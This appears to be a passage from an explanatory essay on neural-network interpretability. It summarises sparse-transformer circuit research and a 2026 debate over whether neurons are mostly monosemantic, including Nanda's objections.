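In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried changing the model instead of the units. They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

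They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same loss on general code. Deleting a circuit's parts and keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

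One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where its sign selects the matching mark. The circuit has specialised parts, and the attention head depends on the output of the neurons. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Gao and colleagues count each place where a component reads or writes as a node, so there are more nodes than neurons.

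Researchers used a circuit for lists to predict an error they might not otherwise have looked for. The model decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text and comparing the result with a threshold. In a text of 20 tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.05 and two give 0.10. But two open brackets in a text of 80 tokens give only 0.025, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The complete model did make this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

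The shared error suggests that the dense models use a similar method, but other methods could also fail on long lists. Gao and colleagues report preliminary results from a more direct approach, training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. At each stage, learned "bridges" translate activations between the two, and training rewards combinations of sparse and dense layers that still give the dense model's predictions. The sparse model can then stand in for the dense one, but, as with a transcoder, it could match the dense model's predictions using a different mechanism.

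*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models one at a time, but could not do the same in dense models such as Pythia-70M. Dense models may contain the same simple circuits in a form that single weights do not reveal, or sparse training may have created the simplicity.

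In sparse training, setting more of a fixed number of weights to zero makes a model's circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider sparse models so inefficient that they will probably never match the most capable models. Their work shows that localised solutions to these tasks are possible, but it cannot show how often ordinary training finds them.

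### Whether neurons are already clean

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had largely misread the evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to produce. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now explains this by the V-shaped outline that both contain, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames.

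Cammarata thinks that most neurons that appear to mix unrelated things started with one concept and expanded from it. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He also re-examined a circuit in which a car feature had seemed to be stored across dog neurons, and concluded that no later neuron uses the combination. If so, the model is not storing the car feature in superposition for later use.

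In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. (A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the audit appears to count each direction as a separate pole.) He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one job. He says a companion paper will give more detail, including on larger models, but it had not appeared when IBTimes UK covered the essay.

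The 90% is not comparable with the 1.7% of neurons judged interpretable in Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*, though some coverage compared the two. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. The 2023 figure was for GPT-2 XL, and Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from that model have one main meaning. Because the model is the same and sampling error is only about four percentage points, the difference must come from better tools or looser criteria.

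Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him and that he does not think the work significantly changes the overall picture. Almost any collection of things can have one meaning if the label is broad enough. A fair test would give people only the label and ask them to predict which new texts activate the neuron. If "V-shaped" predicts this well for objects that were not used to choose the label, the label does more than describe known examples.

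Nanda is also concerned, according to Hindustan Times, that understanding part of what a neuron does may not give a complete picture, because neurons can act in combination. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when a second neuron is also active. This concern applies particularly to circuits, because a description of what activates a neuron gives little information about what later layers do with its output.

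Even if the audit is right, it is evidence about specialisation rather than localisation, since one behaviour could still use thousands of single-purpose neurons. Cammarata's account of growth suggests that some behaviours may involve more neurons in larger models. He finds that a small image model may have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. Recognising cars in general would then take the whole group, though recognising a particular car might still take only a few. To find out how many neurons a behaviour needs, researchers have to ablate the others, as Arora and colleagues did for verb agreement.
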